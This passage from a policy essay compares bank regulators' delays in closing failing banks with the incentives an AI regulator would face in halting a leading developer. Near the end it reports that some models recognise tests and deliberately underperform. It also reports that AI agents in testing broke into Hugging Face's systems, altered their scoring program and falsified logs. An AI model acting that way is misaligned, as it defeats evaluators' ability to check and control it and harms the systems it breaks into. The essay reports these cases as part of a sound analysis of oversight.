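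First Republic, a California bank that lent mainly to wealthy households, stayed open for seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed. It had fewer uninsured deposits and less exposure to interest rates than Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, though more of both than the average bank. Tarullo calls its failure a classic case of contagion and thinks it arguably would have survived if the other two had not failed.

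Supervisors could track withdrawals from First Republic Bank throughout the weeks before it failed in 2023. On 16 March, eleven large banks deposited $30 billion with it to show confidence. On 24 April, it disclosed that its other customers had withdrawn about $100 billion in the first quarter. Officials waited while its managers looked for a buyer or new capital, then closed it on 1 May and sold it to JPMorgan Chase the same day. The FDIC initially estimated its loss at about $13 billion.

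Waiting to close First Republic had a plausible public purpose, since depositors at other banks were still nervous in March and a sale takes time to prepare. It may also have increased the deposit insurer's loss. The bank replaced much of the withdrawn money with loans from the Federal Reserve and other official lenders, which take collateral and so are repaid first. Uninsured depositors who left during those weeks escaped a possible loss and left the insurer with a larger share of any remaining loss. No official review has calculated what closing the bank in March would have cost, and it might have cost more in that month's panic.

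### Credit Suisse

Unlike the American banks that failed in 2023, Credit Suisse was on the international list of global systemically important banks. Between 2012 and 2022 it lost CHF 32.3 billion (a Swiss franc was worth a little more than a dollar in early 2023) and gave its staff CHF 31.7 billion in variable pay. It also paid more than CHF 11 billion in fines, settlements and damages after a series of scandals.

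The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, knew a great deal about these problems. According to its *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), FINMA staff carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high-risk or critical. FINMA also raised the bank's capital requirements, restricted some of its business and completed eleven enforcement proceedings against it from 2012 on. FINMA presents these figures as evidence that even intensive supervision has limits, and says it lacked tools that other supervisors have, such as the power to impose fines and a system for holding senior managers personally responsible.

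Switzerland's parliament set up its own inquiry, which reviewed internal records and held 79 hearings. In its report, *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), the Parliamentary Investigation Committee blames the bank's managers for the crisis and agrees that FINMA used its supervisory tools often. But it found that FINMA very rarely issued formal rulings, which the bank would have had to obey or challenge in court. FINMA mostly set out its demands in letters, and repeated some of them for years.

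FINMA also made a concession on capital. A change in Swiss accounting law was about to lower the value that the bank's parent company could put on its subsidiaries. In 2017 FINMA granted a "regulatory filter" that cancelled the effect on reported capital. If the new accounting cut a subsidiary's value from 50 to 35, for example, the parent could still count the missing 15. FINMA expected the filter to be worth about CHF 8 billion, but it was worth CHF 15.3 billion when the bank first applied it at the end of 2019.

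Without the filter, the parent company's capital ratio would have fallen from 10 per cent at the end of 2019 to 5 per cent in the third quarter of 2022, well below the legal minimum. With the filter, the bank met the requirement, so FINMA did not have to order it to raise capital while investors might still have provided the money. The committee judged the filter lawful but inappropriate and said it stretched the law. The Swiss National Bank, the country's central bank, had expressed reservations when FINMA consulted it.

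The filter resembles the 1979 American ruling on loans to developing countries, in which a supervisor also changed how it measured a limit that large banks were going to exceed. FINMA told the committee that Credit Suisse had agreed to stricter treatment of its subsidiaries only in return for the filter, but the committee found no evidence of this. In its own report, FINMA says the bank met its capital requirements, and blames the parent company's weakness partly on relief that the law had required FINMA to grant since 2013.

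The authorities had more than five months between the first great run on Credit Suisse and its sale:

| Date | What the authorities knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Customers withdrew more than CHF 100 billion after a rumour on social media | Put their crisis committee on its highest alert; FINMA began drafting an order to restructure the bank |
| Early November | The bank might need a state guarantee for central-bank loans | Called a special cabinet meeting, cancelled it, then decided not to ask for the guarantee |
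| Late November | A recovery under the bank's own strategy looked unlikely | Agreed to discuss alternatives with the bank |
| December | Withdrawals since October had reached about CHF 130 billion | The finance minister and the central bank's chairman publicly backed the strategy; FINMA demanded preparations for a sale |
| January–February 2023 | The bank had named four possible buyers | Continued to compare options, without finishing the analysis |

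Swiss law lets FINMA start restructuring a bank when it has well-founded concerns that the bank has serious liquidity problems. That condition was arguably met from October, so the choice to wait fits the definition of forbearance. Officials spent those months making preparations that later gave the government several workable options. They waited partly because they feared the market's reaction. Credit Suisse itself warned that introducing the guarantee early could frighten investors, and the authorities gave weight to this warning when they dropped the plan. However, a troubled bank always has a reason to give such a warning, so it is a poor judge of how investors would react.

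Politics also slowed the response. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, had recommended state guarantees of this kind in 2016, and FINMA and the central bank had asked for one by 2018. The cabinet did not settle the main points of a bill until 2022. Before leaving office at the end of that year, the finance minister told his successor that the bank was stable, although its condition had worsened over Christmas.

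The second run on Credit Suisse came in mid-March 2023. By 19 March FINMA had a restructuring order ready to sign. It would have wiped out the shareholders, written off or converted bonds to create about CHF 73 billion of capital, and replaced the bank's chairman. Foreign supervisors had already seen the plan. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reports that FINMA had given the bank full marks for its resolution planning only months earlier. The government still preferred to arrange a takeover by UBS, Switzerland's other global bank, which paid Credit Suisse's shareholders about CHF 3 billion.

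FINMA's reasons were mostly about uncertainty. No country had restructured a global systemically important bank in this way, and if the attempt had failed, the only step left would have been bankruptcy, whereas if the merger failed, the bonds could still absorb losses. The restructuring would not have produced cash either, so the state would have had to guarantee loans in any case. Swiss officials also understood that their foreign counterparts expected liquidation to cause a serious financial crisis.

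The public sector made CHF 257 billion available, and the central bank lent 168 billion of it. UBS ended the state guarantees in August 2023, and the federal budget lost nothing. The parliamentary committee called the solution appropriate in the circumstances. Still, Swiss officials did not use the rules that the country had spent more than a decade preparing for such a failure.

### Fear, habit, weaker rules or bad judgement

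Fear of contagion explains how supervisors treated these banks near the end much better than it explains their leniency in earlier years. It shaped the rescues of Continental and Citigroup, and the Swiss decisions from November 2022 on. It explains little about why supervisors spared Silicon Valley Bank in 2022, because they did not think its failure would endanger other banks. Zahn (2023), in *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*, reports that the Federal Reserve criticised itself for missing this risk.

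Barr's review put much of the blame on weaker rules. In 2018 Congress relaxed the requirements for all but the biggest banks, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve wrote the change into its rules. According to KQED, the review found that these changes, and a shift towards less assertive supervision, had let problems at the bank fester. Barr was judging changes overseen by Randal Quarles, whom he had recently succeeded. But the review claimed less than its critics implied. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes it as saying that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made it more resilient.

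*A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, from the centre-right American Action Forum, rejects the emphasis on the 2018 law and blames inflation and the Federal Reserve's rapid interest rate increases. Those increases did cause the bank's losses, but every American bank faced them, and most had not put so much uninsured money into long-term bonds. Interest rates therefore cannot explain why this bank failed or why its supervisors missed the danger.

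Two comparisons suggest that the relaxed rules were at most part of the cause. The FDIC, Signature's main federal supervisor, made mistakes similar to the Federal Reserve's. The Federal Reserve had criticised its own supervision in much the same terms after the 2007–2009 crisis, long before the 2018 law. Tarullo adds that the lapses exposed in 2023 had gone on for years under appointees of both parties.

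Tarullo's explanation is about careers inside the agency. Senior officials give examiners a list of priorities. An examiner who works through the list is safe even if the bank later fails for some other reason. One who spends the time on an unlisted concern may neglect a priority, or may ask for formal action and be turned down, after which the bank may take the examiner less seriously. When Tarullo asked supervisors about this over the years, they typically said that their bank's failure was a remote possibility, while displeasing their superiors had immediate consequences. He calls this questioning unscientific. The inspector general's report on Silicon Valley Bank gives his explanation some support, because it indicates that senior officials had made formal action harder to start.

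The examiner resembles the official in the earlier numerical example who counted only part of the later losses, except that the examiner wants to avoid an argument with a superior instead of public blame. Unlike Kane's explanation, this one also applies to healthy banks. Tarullo thinks that Kane overstated how much regulators want to protect their reputations for outside jobs, and that he failed to distinguish agency heads, who leave after a few years, from career examiners, who stay. Since 1991 inspectors general have also had to report on every costly bank failure, so an examiner who worries about later blame has a reason to be strict.

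Tarullo says that supervisors do not appear to have delayed closing banks during the 2007–2009 crisis. This is hard to reconcile with Cole and White's estimate of what delay cost in those years, unless banks' late accounts explain most of that cost. His claim is little help in understanding the very largest banks, since Tarullo himself says the government kept them from failing.

Politics also makes supervisors cautious. In 2006 the agencies proposed guidance to restrain commercial property lending, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many with large losses on such loans. Few voters ask for stricter supervision while credit is easy. Banks always know when supervisors are too strict, but outsiders cannot see when they are too lenient. Switzerland had no equivalent of the 2018 law, but the parliamentary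 committee describes how, from about 2015, Swiss politicians resisted tighter rules because they wanted their large banks to stay competitive.

Misjudgement explains much of the remaining delay. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did not expect interest rates to rise so fast. In 2017 Swiss officials reduced their estimate of how often a systemically important bank would fail, from once every 3 to 10 years to once every 10 to 50. Misjudging a danger is not forbearance, but in some of these cases, such as the failed liquidity test in 2022, officials knew the relevant fact and accepted a convenient explanation for it. After the 2023 bank failures, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called for supervisors' concerns to be escalated sooner. Deadlines for escalation would not help an examiner who had missed a problem, but they would make it harder to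 leave a known problem unaddressed.

### Size without the label

First Republic, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, which failed in 2023, were the second-, third- and fourth-largest bank failures in American history, but they were not among the country's largest banks. At the end of 2022 they ranked 14th, 16th and 29th. None was among the eight American banks listed as globally systemically important, and the law had recently put banks of their size under lighter rules. Yet over a single weekend, officials declared that the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature threatened the financial system.

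The official label was a poor guide to which failures would frighten people. Officials used the exception for Signature but not for First Republic, which was about twice its size. They closed Washington Mutual without it and agreed to use it for Wachovia four days later. The banks' funding, the state of the markets and whether a healthy buyer was ready mattered more than their rank. Silicon Valley Bank's failure threatened other banks mainly because many of them had similar deposits and bond losses.

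The Expert Group on Banking Stability, which advised the Swiss government after the crisis, calls Credit Suisse the first global systemically important bank to face imminent resolution. The authorities had a complete resolution plan but chose another course. The largest banks have also become harder to supervise. The assets of the five largest American bank holding companies grew from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by only about half between 2001 and 2022, and the current leadership has since decided to cut it.

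Selling a failing bank to a healthy rival adds to the difficulty by making the rival larger. JPMorgan Chase bought Washington Mutual and First Republic and is now the largest bank in the United States. UBS became Switzerland's only global bank when it took over Credit Suisse, and no other Swiss bank would be big enough to buy it if it failed. The parliamentary committee wants future rules to take account of UBS's size relative to the country.

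## What harm would spread if a leading AI developer were halted

Officials have often left large banks open because they feared that closing them would harm everyone connected with them. The equivalent claim about AI is that officials would hesitate to halt a leading developer because it is systemically important, meaning so large or connected that stopping it would damage the wider economy. The damage could spread through customers who depend on a developer's models, companies and lenders that depend on its spending, shareholders, and governments that count on it in their rivalry with other countries.

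Most writing on whether AI developers are too big to fail is about bankruptcy. But a developer may be ordered to stop while it still has plenty of money. The order would cause the harms of a bankruptcy only if it lasted so long, or frightened investors so much, that the developer ran out of money.

### How long the money would last

Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's analysis of the prospectus for its share sale. In November it listed on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79 billion of that went to the company, and suppliers bought another $26 billion of shares privately. OpenAI, which has not listed, had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end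 of September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

Both companies have promised to spend far more than this on computing. Anthropic's commitments come to nearly $900 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), and OpenAI's to about $750 billion by the end of the decade. The table is based on a hypothetical total suspension that cuts off all revenue while the computing bills fall due in equal monthly amounts.

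| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Money in hand | about $237 billion | about $130 billion |
| Recent monthly revenue | about $5.6 billion | about $4.2 billion |
| Monthly computing bill | $7.5–10.7 billion | about $15.6 billion |
| Months the money would cover | 22–32 | 8 |

The range for Anthropic spreads its bills over seven to ten years, the length of its cloud contracts, and the figure for OpenAI spreads its bills to the end of 2030. The estimates leave out wages, interest and anything Anthropic has earned or spent since June. The bills will probably start low and rise as new data centres open, so the eight-month estimate for OpenAI may be too pessimistic.

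One month without revenue would cost either company about 2 or 3 per cent of its cash. An order that stopped revenue for weeks would therefore bankrupt neither, but one lasting a year might well bankrupt OpenAI unless its suppliers agreed to wait for payment. An order to stop a training run or hold back a release would not interrupt revenue, although the developer could gradually lose customers to rivals with newer models. OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November 2026, largely because customers were lukewarm about its latest model, GPT-6.2.

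OpenAI is also more exposed because it needs new money. Its operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million at Anthropic, according to World Journal's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*, a Chinese-language account of a Financial Times report. OpenAI had cut a planned funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and was struggling to complete it. No large agency had rated its credit. If a halt frightened investors away, OpenAI would be like a bank that cannot renew its funding, but it would run short of cash much more slowly than Silicon Valley Bank did, because shareholders cannot demand their money back.

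### Customers who depend on one model

When an AI developer is halted, its customers lose a service, as people lose the ability to make payments when a bank fails. The harm depends on how quickly they can replace it. Unlike depositors in a bank run, they have no reason to rush. Many would switch to a rival developer, which would gain from the halt, whereas a bank failure can make depositors suspicious of similar banks.

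A narrow halt in June 2026 gave some evidence of how customers cope. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for everyone to be sure of complying. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said its other models were unaffected. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reported that the company had about 90 minutes to act, and quoted an Indian software executive who warned that a sudden restriction can disrupt entire business processes.

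The reported effects were smaller than that warning suggests. Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5* describes a medical research team that had planned to test Fable 5 and went back to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. The founder of a legal software company worried that American competitors would regain access before his team did. But this was a mild test of the harm a halt could cause. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* reports that the models were new and that developers in India had only recently begun experimenting with them.

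Losing a model would be harder for customers who had used it for a year. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that companies may have built a model into internal tools and autonomous agents, which send it requests automatically. Such a company might have to find every place it used the model, then test a replacement in each.

Spending data suggest that many businesses can switch, at least for routine work. The payments company Ramp studied 70,000 American firms and found that Fable 5's share of their spending on Anthropic's products had stalled at 11 per cent. Firms kept the most expensive model for their hardest tasks and used older Anthropic models or open Chinese ones for the rest, according to Channel 24's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*, a Ukrainian report from summer 2026.

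Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a repost of hostile market commentary, describes a Wall Street Journal chart that shows larger shifts. Of the money that businesses spent on OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI's share rose from about 20 per cent in January to nearly 60 per cent in September, then fell to the mid-30s. The data come from OpenRouter, which offers many developers' models through one connection, so its users probably find switching easier than most. Some of the movement may also be new spending by businesses that never left the other company.

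Public bodies could be slower to switch. Britain's government wants to use AI in health, education, defence and the courts. Bhardwaj argues in *If the AI bubble does burst* that a company these services relied on could not be allowed to collapse. That is true only if a service cannot run on another company's model, which governments can influence when they buy the software. Frazier, a law professor, suggests in The Fulcrum's *Is AI too big to fail?* that public services should keep non-digital procedures for emergencies.

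A total suspension would be much harder on customers than the June order, because they could not fall back on an older model from the same developer. They would also all look for a replacement at once, and rivals might not have enough computing capacity to serve them. Some of the missing capacity would be idle in data centres that the halted developer had rented.

### Lenders, chip makers and data-centre owners

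A developer has the opposite problem from a bank, because it owes money for years while its customers can leave at short notice. According to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default.

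A developer's fixed payment commitments would protect its suppliers during a short halt, and they would lose money only if it stopped paying. Anthropic has promised $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft for cloud computing "regardless of actual usage", as thezvi reports. It has also agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, up to $120.5 billion by 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

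If it did, the losses would fall unevenly. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have other large businesses, but a default would be much harder to survive for Nscale and Lambda, two smaller companies from which Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $86 billion of Nvidia chips. OpenAI is a major customer of Oracle and Nvidia. Suppliers that own Anthropic shares would lose both orders and the value of those shares, much as banks that lend to each other share one another's losses. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought the $26 billion of Anthropic shares sold privately.

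A developer's default would hurt a data-centre owner's lenders only if the owner could no longer pay them. Suppose an owner has borrowed most of the cost of a building, must pay its lenders 12 a year, and rents the building to a developer for 16 a year. If the developer defaults and a new tenant offers 13, the lenders are still paid in full and the owner's profit falls from 4 to 1. If the best offer is 10, the owner cannot pay in full and the lenders share the loss.

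The rent a data center can get from a new tenant depends on why the developer stopped paying. If demand for AI has collapsed generally, there will be few tenants. If officials have halted one developer over a danger in its model, its customers still want AI, and the rivals who take them on need more computing capacity. A halt is less likely than a collapse in demand to ruin lenders, even if both bankrupt the same company.

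This advantage shrinks if several developers have the same fault. Anthropic said the government's standard in the June order would essentially stop all new models from reaching the public if it were applied across the industry. An order that broad would leave nobody to take over the empty buildings. Acharya and Yorulmazer described the same problem in banking, where a regulator can't find good buyers when banks fail together.

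Outside investors already hold some of the debt. Marketing AI Institute's *Is OpenAI Already Too Big to Fail?* reports that companies sold $13.3 billion of securities backed by data centres in 2025, up 55 per cent. Paul Roetzer, the institute's founder, compares this to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison would be strongest if banks or funds held the securities with money they might have to repay quickly. If pension funds or insurers meant to hold them for years, a default would cost them money without starting a run. Some of the financing is in separate vehicles off the companies' balance sheets, so outsiders would struggle to work out who would bear a loss.

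### Shareholders

Anthropic is the first leading AI developer whose shares the public can trade. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November. They later fell by more than a quarter, to below the offer price, although no government had ordered the company to stop anything. By early December they had recovered to 45 per cent above the offer price, which valued the company at roughly $2.2 trillion. OpenAI has postponed its listing until the first half of 2027, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune in September that the company would not rush, according to *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026).

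If a halt cut Anthropic's value in half, about $1.1 trillion would disappear on paper, roughly a tenth of it from the seven founders. Holders of the shares sold in the listing, about 5 per cent of the company, would lose about $59 billion. The company set aside up to 20 per cent of those shares for ordinary investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), who would lose at most about $12 billion if they had kept what they bought.

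These losses would differ from a depositor's because shareholders accepted the risk and have no claim to repayment. The prospectus also warned them that government orders like the June restrictions could happen again and harm the company's reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to train and release its systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

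Falling prices can still spread, because investors who took an order against one developer as a sign of more to come would sell shares in other developers and their suppliers. Pension funds hold many of those shares. According to Freedom Bunker, technology shares fell in October after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annual revenue was running at about $50 billion, not the $70 billion then rumored. They rebounded once OpenAI said it expected to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year. The episode suggests that news about one developer can move the market, though the effect can pass within weeks.

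Anthropic had not yet listed when the June order came, so there was no share price to show how investors reacted. Their later behaviour suggests that they were not badly frightened. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the following quarter, and five months after the order the company completed the largest share sale in history. Revenue had grown faster before, but thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to disappointing models and a strong rival product from OpenAI. The government had lifted the restrictions, so the listing is weak evidence of how investors would treat a company whose main product was still forbidden.

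### Governments that want their own developers to lead

A government may hesitate to halt a developer because it wants to stay ahead of other countries. This concern resembles that of Swiss politicians who resisted tighter rules because they wanted their large banks to stay competitive. It does not involve contagion, since no loss passes from one institution to another.

About 100 cybersecurity leaders called on the government to reverse the June order. They argued that it disarmed defenders while a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, filled the gap with its model GLM-5.2 (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). Anthropic's own defence of Fable 5 weakens their argument. The company said that the abilities worrying the government were widely available in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If so, defenders could have used those models and lost little. If Fable 5 was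 much better than the others, the order took a useful tool from defenders, but also from any attacker who had found a way around its safeguards.

The harm to the country also depends on how long a halt lasts. Schneier and Sanders write in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that Chinese and open models are only a few months behind the leading American ones. A halt of several months could therefore end the halted company's lead, though other American developers could carry on. A few weeks would use up only part of that lead.

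Strategic importance can also be a reason to intervene. The June order cited national security. In February 2026 the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. In neither decision did the government treat the company as indispensable.

### Whether AI developers are too big to fail

The argument over rescuing AI developers became public in November 2025. At a Wall Street Journal event, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the government might "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Under such a guarantee, the government would repay lenders if OpenAI could not pay for its data centres. If lenders saw a 4 per cent chance each year of losing everything, the guarantee would lower the interest they wanted by roughly 4 percentage points, saving OpenAI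 about $4 billion a year on $100 billion of debt. Taxpayers would take on the risk but pay nothing at first.

That evening Friar wrote on LinkedIn that she had "muddied the point" and had meant that business and government should each play their part. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." Within hours Altman wrote that OpenAI "does not have or want government guarantees" for its data centres.

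In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, an essay written a few weeks after the dispute, the policy writer Leicht argues that OpenAI could benefit from seeming too big to fail even if no rescue ever came. A politician who fears a stock-market crash may be slower to withdraw support from the industry, and a lender who expects a rescue will be more willing to sign a contract. Leicht thinks this impression comes from the stock market's dependence on AI, OpenAI's many deals with companies and foreign governments, and the technology's strategic value. He considers it partly a natural result of the company's growth and partly a pose. He thinks Friar's remark damaged the impression because it drew an explicit refusal and made critics suspicious of unrelated proposals, such as public support for chip factories.

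Leicht doubts that a rescue was ever likely. Governments have saved large companies to protect jobs, as with the carmakers in 2008 and 2009, or because of their strategic value, as with the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971. OpenAI employs few people, and a crash would weaken its claim to strategic value. Other companies could use its engineers and computers, though at a lower price, and voters dislike AI enough to make a rescue politically dangerous.

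He also doubts that OpenAI could fail without taking the rest of the industry with it. Later events make that less certain. In autumn 2026 investors grew doubtful about OpenAI but still put more than $100 billion into Anthropic, and one investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing. Money moved from one developer to the other, much as deposits can move from a weak bank to a strong one. But OpenAI has not failed, and an actual default would be a much harder test.

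The economist Gary Smith has argued that OpenAI's creditors could absorb its failure. Much of the $750 billion OpenAI has committed is for computing it has not yet used, so its collapse would cost suppliers mostly future sales. Companies that had already borrowed to build data centres for OpenAI would be worse off. Bhardwaj fears that taxpayers would pay, as they did after 2008, when rescuing the banks cost Britain £23 billion, about £700 per taxpayer. His case depends on public services needing a particular company, and he does not show that they do.

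Schneier, a security expert, and Sanders proposed in August 2026 that the United States should nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them. Public laboratories would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the computers. Executives and investors would get no rescue, so the plan would create less moral hazard than a bailout like Citigroup's in 2008. But Schneier and Sanders also say that the leading models are nearly interchangeable and that rivals give similar ones away. If that is right, most customers could replace a failed developer's products, and the public would have less reason to buy the company. Their stronger argument is that a public laboratory could set its own priorities, which would support public ownership whether or not a developer fails.

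All of these proposals concern a company that has run out of money, but a long halt might itself bankrupt a developer that was solvent when the order arrived. The government could prevent much of the damage by paying suppliers who would otherwise default, while the dangerous model stayed off and shareholders took the loss. Officials did something similar in March 2023 when they closed Silicon Valley Bank and protected its depositors. A promise of no bailout protects taxpayers from a developer's bad investments, but if it also ruled out this kind of help, officials would have another reason to avoid a long halt.

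## Whether an AI regulator would face the same incentives

Supervisors have left failing banks open partly because closing a bank cost them more than it cost the public. The claim that officials would treat a leading AI developer the same way has five premises:

1. People feel the costs of a halt at once and blame the official, but nobody sees the harm that the halt prevents.
2. The evidence of danger is hard to interpret and comes largely from the developer.
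3. Halting a model that officials have already cleared exposes an earlier mistake.
4. Waiting seems to keep open the option of acting later.
5. A developer close to a limit takes more risk, so delay adds to the danger.

Each premise holds only under certain conditions, and the fifth is weaker for AI companies than it was for banks.

### The official's calculation

Suppose stopping a model for three months costs the economy 10 but lets the developer fix a fault that would otherwise have a 2 per cent chance of causing harm worth 1,000. The expected harm from the fault is 20, so the public should want the halt.

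Now suppose the official feels only half of any harm, because it may emerge after the official has left or nobody may trace it back to the decision. Customers, investors and politicians would also blame the official for the halt, and the official minds this blame as much as a loss of 15. Halting is then a loss of 25 for the official (10 plus 15) and waiting is a loss of 10, so the official leaves the model on.

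With these figures, the public should want a halt whenever the chance of harm is above 1 per cent, but the official orders one only above 5 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, the expected harm is 5, so waiting is right for the public too. People who disagree about the probability will therefore disagree about whether an official who waits is showing forbearance or making the right decision.

In the earlier bank example, the supervisor would have closed the bank if either the blame or the reduced responsibility had disappeared. Here the blame alone is enough to cause delay, because even an official who felt the whole harm would compare 25 with 20 and wait. The figures are invented, but one reason to expect more blame in the AI case is that a halted developer, unlike an insolvent bank, may be rich and popular and can say that nothing bad has happened.

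Blame can also make an official too strict. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.5 per cent, but the official expects blame worth 5,500 if a disaster follows a decision to wait. The official's expected loss from waiting is then 0.5 per cent of 6,000, or 30, while the loss from halting is 25. The official halts, although the public would be better off if the official waited.

### Blame for a halt and blame for a disaster

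Regulators of nuclear power may have had this second kind of incentive. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, say that heavy regulation made reactors too expensive and probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. Few people who fall ill from dirty air blame the agency that licenses reactors, but the public would blame it for a meltdown. An AI disaster might be just as easy to trace to the officials who approved a model, which would give them reason to halt too often.

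An AI regulator's incentives would depend largely on what happens when it does nothing. A hesitant regulator leaves a bank open but keeps a nuclear reactor shut, because the reactor needs permission to operate. AI rules could work either way, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a proposed American framework that would work like banking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would have to evaluate each leading model before release, but it could not block the release. The developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed or nervous evaluator would let models through just by being slow.

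A successful halt is also hard to defend afterwards. An open letter in 2023 called for a pause in large AI experiments. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic study of dangerous technologies, calls the letter premature because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. That judgement is possible only because nobody paused. If governments had ordered a pause and no harm had followed, supporters would have called it a success and critics a waste, with little evidence to show who was right.

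The judgement, made in June 2026, may not last either. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

### Evidence from the developer

Inspectors could once read the tools that banks used to make decisions. *Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) gives the example of a scorecard for judging borrowers, a short, stable list of factors that an inspector could trace to the bank's own documents. Companies now rent AI models that keep changing. A frontier developer has much better access to its own models than its customers do, but even the developer may not know at first what a new model can do.

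The public depends heavily on what developers look for and report. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes how Anthropic found in internal tests that its model Claude Mythos Preview could discover software vulnerabilities faster and on a larger scale than any existing tool. The company chose not to release the model to the public. On 7 April 2026 the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve briefed the heads of five large banks about it. A less careful company might not have run the tests or held the model back.

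Bank supervisors work largely from the firm's own records, as an AI regulator might, and they still gave their worst rating to most banks that were within a year of failing. So relying on a firm for information does not keep supervisors from learning that it is in trouble. An official who doesn't know about a problem is also not forbearing, because forbearance means choosing not to act on a known problem.

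AI supervisors would have a harder job, though. A bank examiner can check whether a borrower is paying and compare the bank with thousands that failed earlier. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* (2023) points out that AI has no comparable record of past crises, and that the gap in expertise between regulators and companies is wider than in finance. An AI model may also interfere with its own examination. Researchers have found that some models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents in the July incident altered the program that scored them and falsified logs of their activity.

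OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May, but even with full access, nobody at the company understood its significance until an audit in July. A supervisor relying on the company's reports would have learned of the danger no sooner.

The delay at OpenAI looks like misjudgement. But an official who wanted to wait could use the same kind of evidence to justify the delay, because there would usually be a possible innocent explanation. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors seem to have accepted a convenient explanation even for a shortfall they could measure. Unexplained network traffic would give an official even more room to do the same.

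### Reversing an earlier decision

In Boot and Thakor's model, a supervisor leaves a bad bank open because closing it would make the supervisor look incompetent. Suppose the official in the AI example had cleared the AI model before its release, and withdrawing it would add embarrassment worth 5. The official's total loss from a halt would then be 30, so the official would halt only if the chance of harm were above 6 per cent. A new official who could blame a predecessor, and so received blame of only 5, would halt if the chance were above 3 per cent.

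AI officials would have a better excuse than bank supervisors for missing a problem. A model can pass every available test in March and fail in June because somebody has found a new way around its safeguards, so withdrawing it would reflect new knowledge rather than the official's carelessness. Bad loans, by contrast, are usually there for an examiner to find. But the public may not accept this distinction, so an official who expects a hostile inquiry cannot rely on it.

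Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a fairer inquiry would judge a decision by how people made it, including whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, rather than by its outcome. They propose this for decisions inside companies, but it would suit regulators as well. They also warn that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing very sick patients. An AI official who fears blame might likewise refuse to approve anything new.

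A government could avoid the embarrassment of withdrawing an approval by only receiving reports about models and not clearing them. But it would then have no regular occasion to reject a model, which might be a worse problem.

### The option of acting later

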